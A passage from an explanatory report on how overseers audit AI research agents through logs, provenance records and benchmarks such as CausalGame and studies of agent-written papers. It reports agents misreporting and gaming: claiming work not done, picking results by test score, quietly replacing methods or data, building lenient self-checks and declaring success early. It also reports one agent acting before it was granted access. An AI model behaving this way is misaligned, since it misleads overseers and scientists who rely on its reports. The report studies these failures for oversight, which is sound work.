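Comparing an agent's claims with its own results is not enough to judge whether its proposed mechanism is correct, because an explanation can follow from a wrong result. In *SCIRIGOR* (2026), a benchmark of scientific analysis, GPT-5.6 at low effort scored 97.9% for agreement between its results and its claims, but only 47.2% for the accuracy of the results.

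The honesty score is harder to separate from the mechanism score. Episode 19 counts as honest because the agent rejected the false hint, but it then kept an explanation that its own data contradicted. By Eulig's definition, that should also lower the episode's honesty score. Recording how the agent responded to each contradiction would be clearer than giving the whole episode one score.

Eulig suggests catching wrong explanations by turning each one into a prediction for conditions the agent did not use to support it. For example, if the explanation says that muon events are always wider, an overseer can check whether they are wider at another distance. This check flagged four of the seven cases. Catching the other three required recalculating a measure already known to work, which would not be possible for a real discovery. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so catching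 all seven does not show how well the checks would work on new ones.

The check also needs enough data. At 25 metres, even the correct early-light measure failed to show the expected order in 11 of 26 runs, because there were so few photons. A single run at that distance could therefore make a sound explanation look wrong. Gemini's reversal at 25 metres was probably noise, since muon events were wider there when Eulig combined all the runs. The agent should have run more simulations instead of inventing a cause.

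The sample is small, as Eulig acknowledges, and one person classified every episode. A count of 4 in 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Claude gave three wrong explanations with the open question and none with the five required steps, but if the instructions made no difference, all three would still fall in the open-question group about one time in 12. The episodes show that this failure happens, but measuring how often agents ignore evidence would take much larger tests.

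McCormick (2026), in *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure*, argues that many incompatible mechanisms can fit the same observations. A larger sample would not answer this more basic objection. For example, the nineteenth-century theory that bad air caused disease predicted outbreaks quite well, because foul places were unhealthy. Eulig could score mechanisms because the physics was already known. In a real discovery, nobody yet knows the correct mechanism, so a high score might only mean that an explanation sounds familiar to the judge.

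This is a good reason not to certify a mechanism as correct, but an overseer can still reject a wrong one. McCormick suggests tests for which the rival mechanisms predict different results, or a list of the mechanisms that the evidence has not ruled out. Eulig's data provide a good example of such a test. If the length of the track spread muon arrival times evenly, discarding the latest 5% of photons would reduce the standard deviation of those times by about 5%. At 10 metres it fell by 64%, from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds, so a few late photons caused most of the spread, rather than the length of the track.

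## Auditing research agents from their papers and from their logs

Eulig could reject the agents' explanations about muons because their own tables contradicted them. Other faults leave no contradiction in the paper. If an agent tries 20 methods and reports only the best score, every sentence of its paper can be true. To find that fault, an overseer needs the trace log, the step-by-step record of the agent's actions, tool calls, code and outputs. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much difference the log makes.

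### Four tests of two AI scientist systems

Luo and colleagues studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems from 2025 that take a research task and produce a paper. Much stronger agents exist now, so the failure rates describe the systems of that year. The task was to classify strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as that a string must contain exactly three triangles. The team invented the task so that no language model could have seen it in training.

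In one test, the systems had to choose four datasets from a list of 20 without being told how hard each one was. When the list included the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of The AI Scientist v2's choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the list left those scores out. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets 82% of the time, regardless of how the list was ordered.

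To catch programs that had seen the test answers, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. Four of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs scored between 97% and 100%. The system had cut down the supplied dataset or made up a new one, rather than seeing the test answers, and its papers sometimes left this out. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed neither. The ceiling worked much like a negative control, since a score far above it had to come from something other than learning the rule, even if nobody had thought of the cause.

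A third test offered two equally valid measures of accuracy, but errors in the test labels lowered one more than the other. Neither system consistently picked the measure with the higher score. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first. When the shape-weighted measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, and when the other came first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used its own measures instead.

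The clearest failure was in how the systems chose which result to report. The team gave each system five candidate projects and then swapped their test scores, so that the project with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen that project before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory chose it 1% of the time before the swap and 10% afterwards. Choosing by test score inflates the reported result even when all the methods are equally good. If 20 such methods have test scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average.

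### What the auditor gained from logs and code

Luo and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for each of the four faults in 200 projects, half of which had the fault. With only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the paper, logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. The gain was largest for test data leaking into training, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%. Logs and code were added together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

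An auditor this accurate can help people choose which projects to check, but it can't establish that a project is faulty. It flagged 78% of the faulty projects and 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten is faulty, it would correctly flag 78 out of 1,000 projects and wrongly flag 270, so only 22% of its flags would be right.

The test also assumed that the logs were accurate. Some faults were rare in the systems' own work, so the team planted them by hand, and for data leakage it edited the logs to match. An agent that hid a leak would not record it in its logs.

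Some developers already audit this way. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated system that generated 166 papers. Under its review standard, reviewers check each manuscript against its code, logs and raw output for eight kinds of integrity failure.

### 135 papers on open problems

A year later, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave much stronger agents harder work in *Into the Unknown*. The team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, recruited ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, all computational, in fields from plasma physics to materials science. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every follow-up, with no time limit and up to five rounds to improve it. The instructions listed every condition in advance, including that each number in the paper had to trace to a log entry. Another AI model, GPT-6 Astra,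 judged each paper four times, along with its code and logs.

None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The table counts the defects, and many submissions had several.

| Defect | Submissions, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
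| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparison or conclusion | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

The study has no category for confounders or missing controls, so it doesn't estimate how often either produced a result. The rows on held-out data and misleading comparisons come closest. A paper could also pass every integrity criterion and still be confounded. For example, a chemist can honestly report every step of an experiment without knowing that the flask contains palladium.

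A submission failed the whole check if it failed a single criterion. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the judgments and counted 2,376 integrity criteria, or about 18 per submission. An agent that independently met each criterion 95% of the time would meet all 18 only 40% of the time. But strictness explains little of the result, because 104 submissions would still have failed if the pass mark had been 90% of the criteria. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed.

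The exact figure of 114 also depends on the judge, which is a particular concern because GPT-6 Astra was judging its own papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions, it passed 12, compared with six for the original judge, although both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first. The scientists read some of the papers, and the automated grading agreed with all 41 of their judgments about whether a paper had met its research goal, but this did not directly test the integrity verdicts.

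Lee and colleagues did not repeat Luo's comparison by having auditors grade the papers alone, but one of their examples shows how a missing experiment can get past an agent's final checks. An agent running Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent built a completeness check from the launch script's list, and the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete. The four missing runs were not on that list, so only a comparison with the original plan could reveal them. The researchers read the logs of 64 submissions and found overly lenient checking in 58.

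Such a comparison also requires a plan. In 128 of the 135 submissions, required files or records were missing or inadequate. These included time-stamped plans written before the evaluation, training logs for each random seed and records of attempted work.

### Real numbers from the wrong run

Searching an agent's files for each number in its paper misses most unsupported results, because the number is usually there but belongs to a different result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from these papers by hand and found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files as the result of a different experiment, measure or run, and the other six did not appear at all. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are real values reported as the wrong result.

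In one case, an agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but the value came from the baseline run. In another, the only match for an overhead factor of 1.57 was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. A simple search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. It also found a match for 88% of decoys, which the researchers made by slightly changing the real values.

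Their own checker compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the matching value in the files. It certifies the number only if the overlap is large enough and exceeds the overlap for ten decoys. Of the 85 results it certified, 78 were correctly attributed. But most of the results it did not certify were also fine (57% in one sample and 72% in another), so a missing certificate is a reason to look further, not evidence of misconduct. A language model recognised nearly all the supported numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven.

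Misattribution can hide a confounder as well as create a false result. A claim about an effect depends on comparing at least two runs, and an overseer who doesn't know which runs were compared can't check what else differed between them.

### Provenance records step by step

A provenance record links each result to the materials, instruments, settings, data and decisions that produced it. A common way to structure one is PROV, a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. It has three basic parts:

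- An *entity* is a thing, such as a bottle of reagent, a sample, a data file or a version of a program.
- An *activity* happens over a period of time, such as a synthesis, a measurement or an analysis.
- An *agent* bears responsibility for an activity. In PROV this can be a person, an organisation or software, so the term is broader than "research agent".

Activities use entities and generate new ones. For example, a measurement uses a sample and generates a data file, and an analysis uses that file and generates a yield. Each activity also links to the agents responsible for it, and one agent can act on behalf of another, as a robot's software does for a laboratory.

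This model can describe a research agent with some extra detail. The agent's instructions, the files it read and its replies are entities, and each tool call is an activity. The record should also identify the exact model and its settings, because another version can make a different decision from the same instructions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Yin and colleagues for agents to record events in a form that links each claim in a paper to the files it is based on. Yin and colleagues also sketch a program to check those links, but do not implement it.

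Self-driving labs usually also keep an *event log*, a chronological list of what each machine did. Provenance links show which sample a result came from, and the event log shows what else was happening at the time. An overseer needs to join the two using shared sample numbers and clock times. In the Tokyo diamond experiment, for example, joining them would show which measurements came after someone switched on the room lights.

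### From a surprising yield back to palladium

Suppose a laboratory had kept such a record for the amine in the Suzuki case, and an overseer wants to know what could explain a 98% yield. The query starts at the yield, finds the activity that generated it, lists what that activity used, and repeats this for every item on the list. In short,

history of *x* = inputs to *x* + the history of each input

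The table follows the branch that leads to the amine.

| Entity | Activity that generated it | Inputs to that activity |
|---|---|---|
| 98% yield | Analysis | Raw measurement, calibration, analysis code |
| Raw measurement | Instrument run | Reaction sample, instrument method |
| Reaction sample | Suzuki coupling | **Amine batch 7**, boronic acid, aryl bromide, potassium carbonate, stir bar 12 |
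| Amine batch 7 | Column chromatography | Crude amine, silica, solvents |
| Crude amine | Synthesis | Starting materials, **palladium catalyst**, phosphine |

The query reaches a palladium catalyst five steps back. This shows that some palladium could have survived the purification, but it doesn't show that any did. The other branches also matter, because stir bar 12 may have picked up palladium in an earlier reaction.

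The overseer can then run the query forwards to find every coupling that used an amine with no palladium in its history. If there are none, the laboratory has never run the control experiment that settled the real case, and the overseer can request it.

Someone still has to think of palladium, as outside chemists did when they read the Hefei team's procedure. An overseer could rely less on luck by keeping a list of substances known to cause the claimed effect and searching every result's history for them.

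### What a laboratory should record

The cases so far suggest which fields a record needs. A laboratory can fill in many of them automatically if its bottles and equipment have barcodes.

| Field | What to record | Confounder it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Reagent lot | Supplier, lot number, date opened, and full synthesis for anything made in-house | A contaminated bottle, or metal left over from synthesis |
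| Equipment and position | Identity and past use of stir bars, vessels and columns, and the well on each plate | Carry-over between reactions, edge effects |
| Run order | Planned order and actual start time of every run, including controls | Drift that favours one condition |
| Instrument state | Settings, last calibration, warm-up time, background signal, tip or column in use | A fading detector or a damaged part |
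| Surroundings | Temperature, humidity, lighting and gas supply over time | Changes in the room that affect the signal |
| Discarded runs | Every attempt, the reason for rejecting it, and whether anyone had seen the result | Selective reporting |
| Analysis version | Code, software versions, parameters, random seeds, and data before and after each step | Patterns that the processing itself creates |
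| Plan and changes | Time-stamped acceptance criteria, and who changed them and when | Criteria chosen to fit the result |
| Decisions | Model version, instructions, tool calls and replies, human approvals | An unrecorded intervention, or a choice based on test data |

The log needs to record when each run actually happened as well as the planned order, because a robot that retries failed runs at the end of the day can undo the randomisation. For discarded runs, the number of attempts is as important as the reasons for discarding them. An overseer who knows that a result is the best of 20 can allow for the selection, even if each rejection seemed reasonable.

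### Checking a log against what the agent produced

A detailed log can still be wrong about whether a step worked. Kim (2026), in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, gave 16 separate sessions of Claude Opus 5 up to a week to search a database of 12,499 porous crystals for the one that stores methane best. Before the main experiment, two other agents tested the set-up for 65.5 hours and exposed more than a dozen faults in which a signal of success referred to the wrong object.

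The simulation program, for instance, could finish with the standard success code after a fatal error in its input, because the code meant only that the program had ended normally, not that it had calculated anything. A set-up script would have supplied the wrong database while reporting that it had verified the files. Files meant to show that an agent was active kept updating even when its session was stuck or dead. Kim therefore made it a rule to count a simulation as successful only if the expected output existed, and a session as active only if its transcript was growing.

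In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps when AI agents tried to reproduce published machine-learning research. Their auditing system, ABE-Ralph, first turns the original paper into a list of required components, data, baselines and measures. It then compares the agent's results with the published numbers, checks whether the code and logs fit the paper's claims, and analyses the program's structure for the required components.

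ABE-Ralph ran successfully 93% of the time, but 17 of the 30 runs had at least one fault. In 16 of them, the agent stopped early while claiming to have validated everything. In six runs it changed the experimental procedure without saying so, and in five it left out or replaced the core method. Two runs had correct numbers under non-standard names, a much less serious problem.

One agent had to reproduce a system that finds relevant documents and then generates an answer. The generator failed to compile, so the agent replaced it with a program that looked up exact matches. The scores still agreed with the published ones, and a log of scores would not have shown the replacement. Another agent could not download a model's pretrained weights, so it trained the model from scratch. This invalidated the comparison with other methods, because any difference could have come from the missing pretraining.

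Yu and colleagues found that removing the check on meaning lowered the average score for the reproductions the most, by 5.5 points from 44.2. Removing the check on program structure lowered it by 1.6 points, and removing the check on numbers lowered it by 0.7. This score measures the quality of the reproductions, not the share of faults caught. A run counted as clean if it passed ABE-Ralph's own three checks, so the count of 17 doesn't account for any fault that all three missed. Analysing source code also can't show how much of a program ran, as Chen and colleagues found with the RNA design programs.

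### When the product is reproducible and still wrong

Kim's main experiment shows the limits of checking the product. Eight of the 16 agents had to pass enforced checks, including rerunning their headline calculation from saved files. All eight did so, but only one of the eight agents without enforced checks did. Yet 15 of the 16 agents named the same unsound crystal as the best material, with a capacity of about 207 cubic centimetres of methane per cubic centimetre, compared with about 199 for the best sound material.

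The database entry for the winning crystal lacked the negatively charged ions that sit between the layers of the real material. Someone preparing the entry had removed them along with the leftover solvent, and the simulation left that space open to methane. At least ten agents noticed odd features, such as exposed copper atoms and a very low density, but took them as explanations for the crystal's excellent performance. One agent correctly calculated that the copper carried a charge of +8, then balanced it with negative groups that were not in the file.

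Rerunning the calculation could not reveal the missing ions, because every rerun used the same file. Comparing the agents' results would not have revealed them either, because the reported capacities agreed closely, with a standard deviation of only 0.12. A provenance record that went back to the published crystal structure would have shown what the preparation step removed, but one that began with the database would also have looked complete. Comparing the two chemical formulas would have revealed the problem.

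### A lab agent with limited authority

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the University of Toronto that creates much of its record before each measurement starts. Its agent decides which samples to send to an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. In the test, people prepared 28 small reactions to find which oxidant produced the most 4,4'-dimethylazobenzene, an organic dye.

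A researcher first approves the goal, instrument method, permitted samples and maximum number of injections, and separately switches on the agent's access. Each request then passes through four stages:

1. Software around the agent checks the emergency stop, the access switch and the approved limits.
2. The laboratory server confirms that the sample exists and creates a measurement record before the request joins the queue.
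3. A program on the instrument's computer checks the method and whether the instrument is free.
4. The system checks the instrument's status straight after submission to catch a failed launch.

Creating the record in the second stage makes it harder for a failed run to disappear. Another program watches for finished measurements, copies their files and starts the agent's next turn only when new data arrives. The databases keep the raw files, analyses, successive plans, conversations and every tool call with its result.

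During the real experiment, these checks refused or deferred 12 requests out of 465 tool calls. In one of them, the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had switched on access. The agent also flagged two samples as possible failed transfers, and neither gave usable data. Both remain in the record. The record also includes 12 injections made outside the approved campaign, so an overseer who looked only at the campaign's 20 injections would miss more than a third of the total.

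In the same experiment, a change made by the researcher bypassed the approval step. The researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30, but the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the database. A system that records an agent's requests should put its overseers' changes through the same process.

These checks control what the agent may do but don't test whether its conclusions are confounded. Each condition had only one reaction, so a contaminated well could have changed the ranking. The log does not yet cover sample preparation, so a query like the one for palladium could go no further than the plate.

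### The limits of better records

Auditors can't check a variable that was never recorded. If the Tokyo laboratory had known nothing about its lights, auditors would still have seen a sudden step in the signal log, but not its cause. Keeping leftover material from important experiments helps, because a chemist can test it years later for a contaminant nobody suspected at the time.

The volume of records is a more practical problem. Alfaqeeh and colleagues extracted 14,577 numbers from 99 papers, or about 147 per paper. At three minutes per number, a person would need more than seven hours to trace those in a single paper. Their automatic checker did not finish on 33 of the 135 submissions, mostly because the files were too large or took too long to process.

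Checking a random sample works well for common faults. If a fraction *f* of entries is false, the chance of finding at least one in *n* checks is roughly

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of entries are false, 60 checks would find at least one false entry about 95% of the time. But if only one of the 147 numbers in a paper is false, 60 checks have a 41% chance of including it. It is therefore better to trace every number behind the main claim and sample the rest.

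False or selective entries are harder to deal with. Each log entry can include a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that anyone can detect a later change. This does not catch an entry that was false from the start, or a run the agent never logged. A stronger defence is for the instrument's computer to keep its own log, which the agent cannot edit. If the instrument recorded 32 injections and the agent reported 20, the overseer knows to ask about the other 12. Luo and colleagues warn that their methods may miss more deliberate misuse, or faults that never appear in the logs.

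Companies also have commercial reasons to keep records private, but they can still allow audits. Molecule.one, for example, could let an outside auditor inspect its unreleased well-by-well results under a confidentiality agreement. A laboratory can also publish cryptographic hashes of its files when it creates them, so that it can later prove it has not changed the files without revealing their contents in advance.

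The time and money an audit requires are a weak objection to auditing computational research. Lee and colleagues needed about 63 hours to evaluate submissions that had taken 1,943 hours to produce, roughly 3% as long. A physical laboratory also has to buy sensors, label bottles and store samples, and if an audit points to a possible confounder, the laboratory has to pay for another experiment to test for it.

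## Tests of whether agents question their own results

An audit can find a confounder only after the agent has done the work, so it would take less effort for the agent to catch the problem itself. To do that, the agent has to notice that something doesn't fit, test whether the problem is real, and change its claim if it is. Suppose an agent notices 90% of the problems in its work, tests half of those, and changes its claim after half of the tests that confirm a problem. It then corrects 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 23%, of its false claims. Noticing every problem would raise that only to 25%.

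An agent can also withhold a claim before it knows what went wrong, as the diamond-spin agents did when they ruled their first run inconclusive. Four studies from 2026 give some idea of how often agents question their own results.

### A game with planted confounders

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, consists of 14 simulated games in which the obvious reading of the data is wrong. (This is a different group from the one that audited RNA designs.) The agent designs a drone by setting the armour on seven parts, including the engine and antenna, and tries to get as many drones as possible through a hostile canyon. Hidden equations determine which drones survive.

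In most games the agent starts with records of earlier flights. It can then send out 200 test drones in up to ten batches, change the design between batches, ask for extra measurements and analyse the data in Python. It learns how many drones survived, but it sees damage only on those that came back. Finally, it submits one design and a short report explaining the choice, and the simulator flies that design 1,000 times. In 13 of the games, the agent wins if at least 75% of the final fleet survives.

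The games contain three kinds of trap:

- *Selection bias* means that the data leave out some cases in a way that depends on the outcome. Here, the missing cases are the drones that never returned.
- *Hidden confounders* appear in games where an unseen zone determines both a drone's altitude and the electromagnetic interference it meets. Low-flying drones fail more often, but interference is the cause.
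- *Noisy measurements* have an error of 20% in storms and 5% in clear weather.

MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), an article from the university that led the work, traces the altitude game to William Farr. In 1850s London, Farr found that cholera deaths fell with elevation and concluded that height protected people, when the cause was contaminated water in low-lying districts. The game's equation for failure does not include altitude, although better engines are the tempting purchase. At an interference level of 0.8 on the game's scale, the chance of failure is 60% with a shield setting of 25, 39% with a signal filter, and zero with both.

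### Working through the antenna game

In the basic antenna game, adding armour to the antenna is the wrong answer because a working antenna emits a signal that the enemy can detect. If a storm destroys the antenna early, the drone flies on without emitting a signal. The evidence appears to favour armour because most of the surviving drones have damaged antennas and, as Chen and colleagues describe them, the flight records show better survival with more antenna armour.

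The published equations show how armour makes things worse. If a storm does damage *d* and the antenna has armour *x*, then

antenna health = 50 − *d* + the smaller of 3.5*x* and 0.8*d*

with a minimum of zero. The chance of detection is *b* + 0.75 × health/50 while the antenna works and 0.3*b* once it is destroyed, where *b* is the background chance. The table uses a storm damage of 60 and a background chance of 20%.

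| Antenna armour | Health after the storm | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 31% |
| 10 | 25 | 58% |
| 20 | 38 | 77% |

The agent has to set the antenna armour itself, keep everything else the same, and count the survivors among all the drones it sent out. Studying the survivors' damage more closely would not help, because those reports leave out the drones that the enemy detected and shot down. Suppose the true survival rates are 82% without antenna armour and 60% with armour of 10. With 50 drones in each group, half the agent's budget, the expected difference is about 2.5 standard errors. Alternating the two designs between batches would also guard against drift.

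That comparison supports only the effect claim. To test the mechanism, the agent can split the results by weather. If silence protects the drones, removing the armour should help in storms, which destroy the exposed antenna, and make little difference in calm weather, when the antenna works with or without armour. If the unarmoured design is better for some unrelated reason, removing the armour should help in both kinds of weather.

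Some agents found a good setting and then abandoned it. In 9.7% of 504 sessions on the antenna games, the agent tried armour of 5 or less but submitted a design with 10 or more. Claude Opus 4.5 once saw 70% survival with armour of 5 and then submitted 10. Chance may explain part of this, since the survival rate in a batch of 20 drones has a standard error of about nine percentage points. An agent should therefore repeat the test before rejecting a design over one poor batch.

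### What the scores measure

None of the 30 models reached 75% survival on average. Claude Opus 4.5 did best with 68.0%, compared with calculated optimums of 78% to 85%. More computing time for reasoning did not clearly help. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its normal setting, 67.8% at the high setting and 65.4% at the highest.

Scores varied widely between games. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 79% across the six antenna games, which is above the winning threshold, and 70% across six of the altitude games. Its overall score is lower mainly because it scored 31% and 27% in two games where conditions change between the test flights and the final ones. In one of these, storms affect 70% of the test flights but only 30% of the final flights, which reverses the best setting. The agent cannot detect this change through its own experiments because it happens after they end. In the other, the nine highest-scoring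 models all scored between 31% and 35%, so that game hardly distinguishes good reasoning from bad.

The scores for explanation are more worrying, because only 5% to 7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning. Three AI judges graded each session out of 16 points, 11 of them for causal reasoning, such as identifying the mechanism and avoiding the trap. Even in the antenna games, the sessions with the highest survival averaged 0.42 out of 1 on one of the three causal criteria. Some agents may have understood more than they wrote, because the printed instructions set a survival target without asking for a causal explanation. Still, the scores seem to measure something useful. Among designs with 75% to 85% survival in testing, those from agents with good causal scores did 3.0 points better in the final flights, while the others did 4.5 points worse.

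In 39 sessions, the agent reported success for a design that fell well short of the threshold. GLM-4.7 reported its mission complete before it received the final result, which was 50.1%.

### Evidence that agents collect and don't use

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines the steps agents take to reach an answer. It covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight fields. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the metal ions in a solution.

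For a sample of the traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each relevant step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment. It then linked the steps, for example to show that a piece of evidence contradicted a hypothesis, and had to support every label and link with a quotation from the trace. The researchers searched the resulting diagrams for patterns such as ignored evidence, where the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In one case, an agent retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, but guessed without consulting it. On 25 traces that people also labelled, the model agreed with them 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the three models under test.

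Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the traces and made an untested claim in 53%. They never updated a belief in 71% of the traces, and refuting evidence led them to revise one in only 26%.

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of 619 annotated tasks. The share of evidence they ignored could be much lower. An agent that obtained 20 results per task and had an independent 5.5% chance of ignoring each one would reach the same 68%. Some of these lapses are probably harmless. Agents ignored evidence at least once in 82% of procedural tasks, where they performed best, and in 60% of tasks that depended on testing hypotheses.

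The 26% figure has a similar problem, because it covers all traces, including any in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and needed no revision. A better measure would count only traces in which the evidence contradicted the agent's belief. In one of the clear failures to revise, an agent proposed a molecule that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, saw a signal from three, noted the mismatch and submitted the molecule anyway.

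Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the language model matters far more than the scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and runs its tools. The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success, the task for 30.1% and the scaffold for 1.5%. But they compared only two simple scaffolds, one that asked the model to write out its reasoning before each action and one that passed its commands directly to the tools. Choosing between these two made little difference, but a scaffold with an independent reviewer or compulsory controls could still matter more. In the drone games, Chen and colleagues found that replacing a simple scaffold with a more capable one, OpenCode, raised average survival by 6.9 points across five models but did not improve causal understanding.

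Another experiment supports the view that instructions alone don't explain the problem. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps improved results on procedural tasks, but on tasks that required testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution.

### Naming a flaw and reporting the result anyway

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (August 2026), Fei, Liu and colleagues found that agents often notice serious problems. They turned published papers into 100 research tasks, gave each agent the background and the unresolved question, and withheld the paper's findings. Eight combinations of model and software each attempted every task, for 800 runs in total. At the end of each run, the agent reviewed its own report. An AI judge then checked the report, code, logs and data for 45 kinds of failure.

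In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a critical problem during its review and then reported the same conclusion. This was the most common failure.

In one run, the task was to predict how much heating and cooling buildings would need. The agent reported that a simple, interpretable model had 22.4% less error than a neural network. But the neural network explained only 7.6% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that more than 60% is typical. In its review, the agent admitted that the main claim relied on "a baseline that is almost certainly broken" and called the finding uninterpretable. Yet it didn't retrain the network, add the simple forecast requested in the review, or drop the claim, and it left the 22.4% figure in the opening of the abstract.

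The 82.5% rate is uncertain. On 50 runs that experts also checked, 15% of the judge's flags were wrong, and it missed 19% of the failures the experts had found, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Fei and colleagues also have less confidence in the group of failures that includes this one, because those failures take more judgement to identify. Human scientists often list limitations without changing their conclusions, which is reasonable if the conclusion still holds. In the heating example the conclusion did not hold, but it will sometimes be hard for a judge to determine whether a flaw invalidates the conclusion.

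Still, in most of these runs the agent had noticed a problem but did not test it or change its claim, so a failure to notice flaws cannot explain this result.

### Organon's corrections to itself

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reported more encouraging behaviour. Organon is an agent that tries to improve computer programs. A fixed evaluator scores each attempt, and between rounds the agent can rewrite its own search methods, memory and measuring tools. The team ran it once on each of 21 tasks, with up to 100 attempts per task. In every run, the agent corrected at least one of its own measuring tools or earlier revisions, and in 12 runs it withdrew a revision. Four of its corrections follow.

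| What the agent noticed | What it found when it checked | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of its first eight programs for a graphics chip failed | The test software recognised a certain line of code only if the line was not indented | Told later workers about the rule, and one failed program then ran 12 times as fast as the standard version |
| Its best program on another task had a speedup of 3.29 | Four more runs of the same program gave 3.02 to 3.22 | Ranked programs by the average of repeated runs |
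| Strong programs vanished from its collection while a weak one stayed | Its selection rule was keeping the five weakest | Reversed the rule and restored a program from which the final winner descended |
| A check for lost performance never raised an alarm | The check counted unfinished solutions as complete | Corrected the definition, which exposed a program that had lost 12 completed solutions |

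The first row is a real artifact, since the test software made working programs look like failures. In the second, the agent questioned a result in its favour. These are good examples of noticing, testing and revising. But Organon was correcting its own search tools, and it made no causal claim about the outside world that a hidden confounder could have made false.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in their models, in the feedback their agents received and in what they counted.

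| Study | Models | Feedback during a run | What one case is enough to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ríos-García and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B | Results from tools | Ignoring a result |
| Chen and colleagues | 30, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | Survival in small batches | Not applicable (average scores) |
| Fei and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max, MiniMax-M3 | A measurable target in 30 tasks, none in 70 | Naming a critical flaw and keeping the conclusion |
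| Ahmed and colleagues | Mostly DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | A score after every attempt | Correcting a tool or revision |

Newer models are probably not the main reason for Organon's better record. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a close relative of Organon's model, took part in both the drone games and the 100-task study. In early drone runs, it often searched the simulator's software for the answer instead of experimenting, until Chen and colleagues closed the loophole. Newer models were also not consistently better within the studies. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65.4% in the drone games, below the older Opus 4.5. In the 100-task study, Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest failures, about 14 per run compared with 18 for Qwen3.7-Max. But naming a flaw without acting on it was among the ten most common failures for seven of the eight systems.

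None of the four studies included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Lee and colleagues tested both models on open problems, but their integrity check doesn't show how often an agent looked for a confounder.

Clearer feedback is a more convincing explanation. Seven of Organon's first eight programs failed, which gave it an obvious reason to examine the test software, and it could see in the next round whether a repair had worked. In the 100-task study, the agent reviewed its own work at the end, and 70 of the tasks had no score that would improve if it fixed the problem. Scores do not explain every correction, though. Organon found its faulty selection rule in the records of which programs it had kept, and Ahmed and colleagues note that the score alone would not have revealed it.

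A score is also less helpful for catching an error that raises it. On some of the 30 tasks with a measurable target, agents pursued the target and ignored the science. One agent was supposed to learn the solution of an equation from training data, but it found the exact answer in the instructions and submitted that without reading the data. A contaminated reagent that increases the yield creates a similar problem, because the agent has no poor score to investigate.

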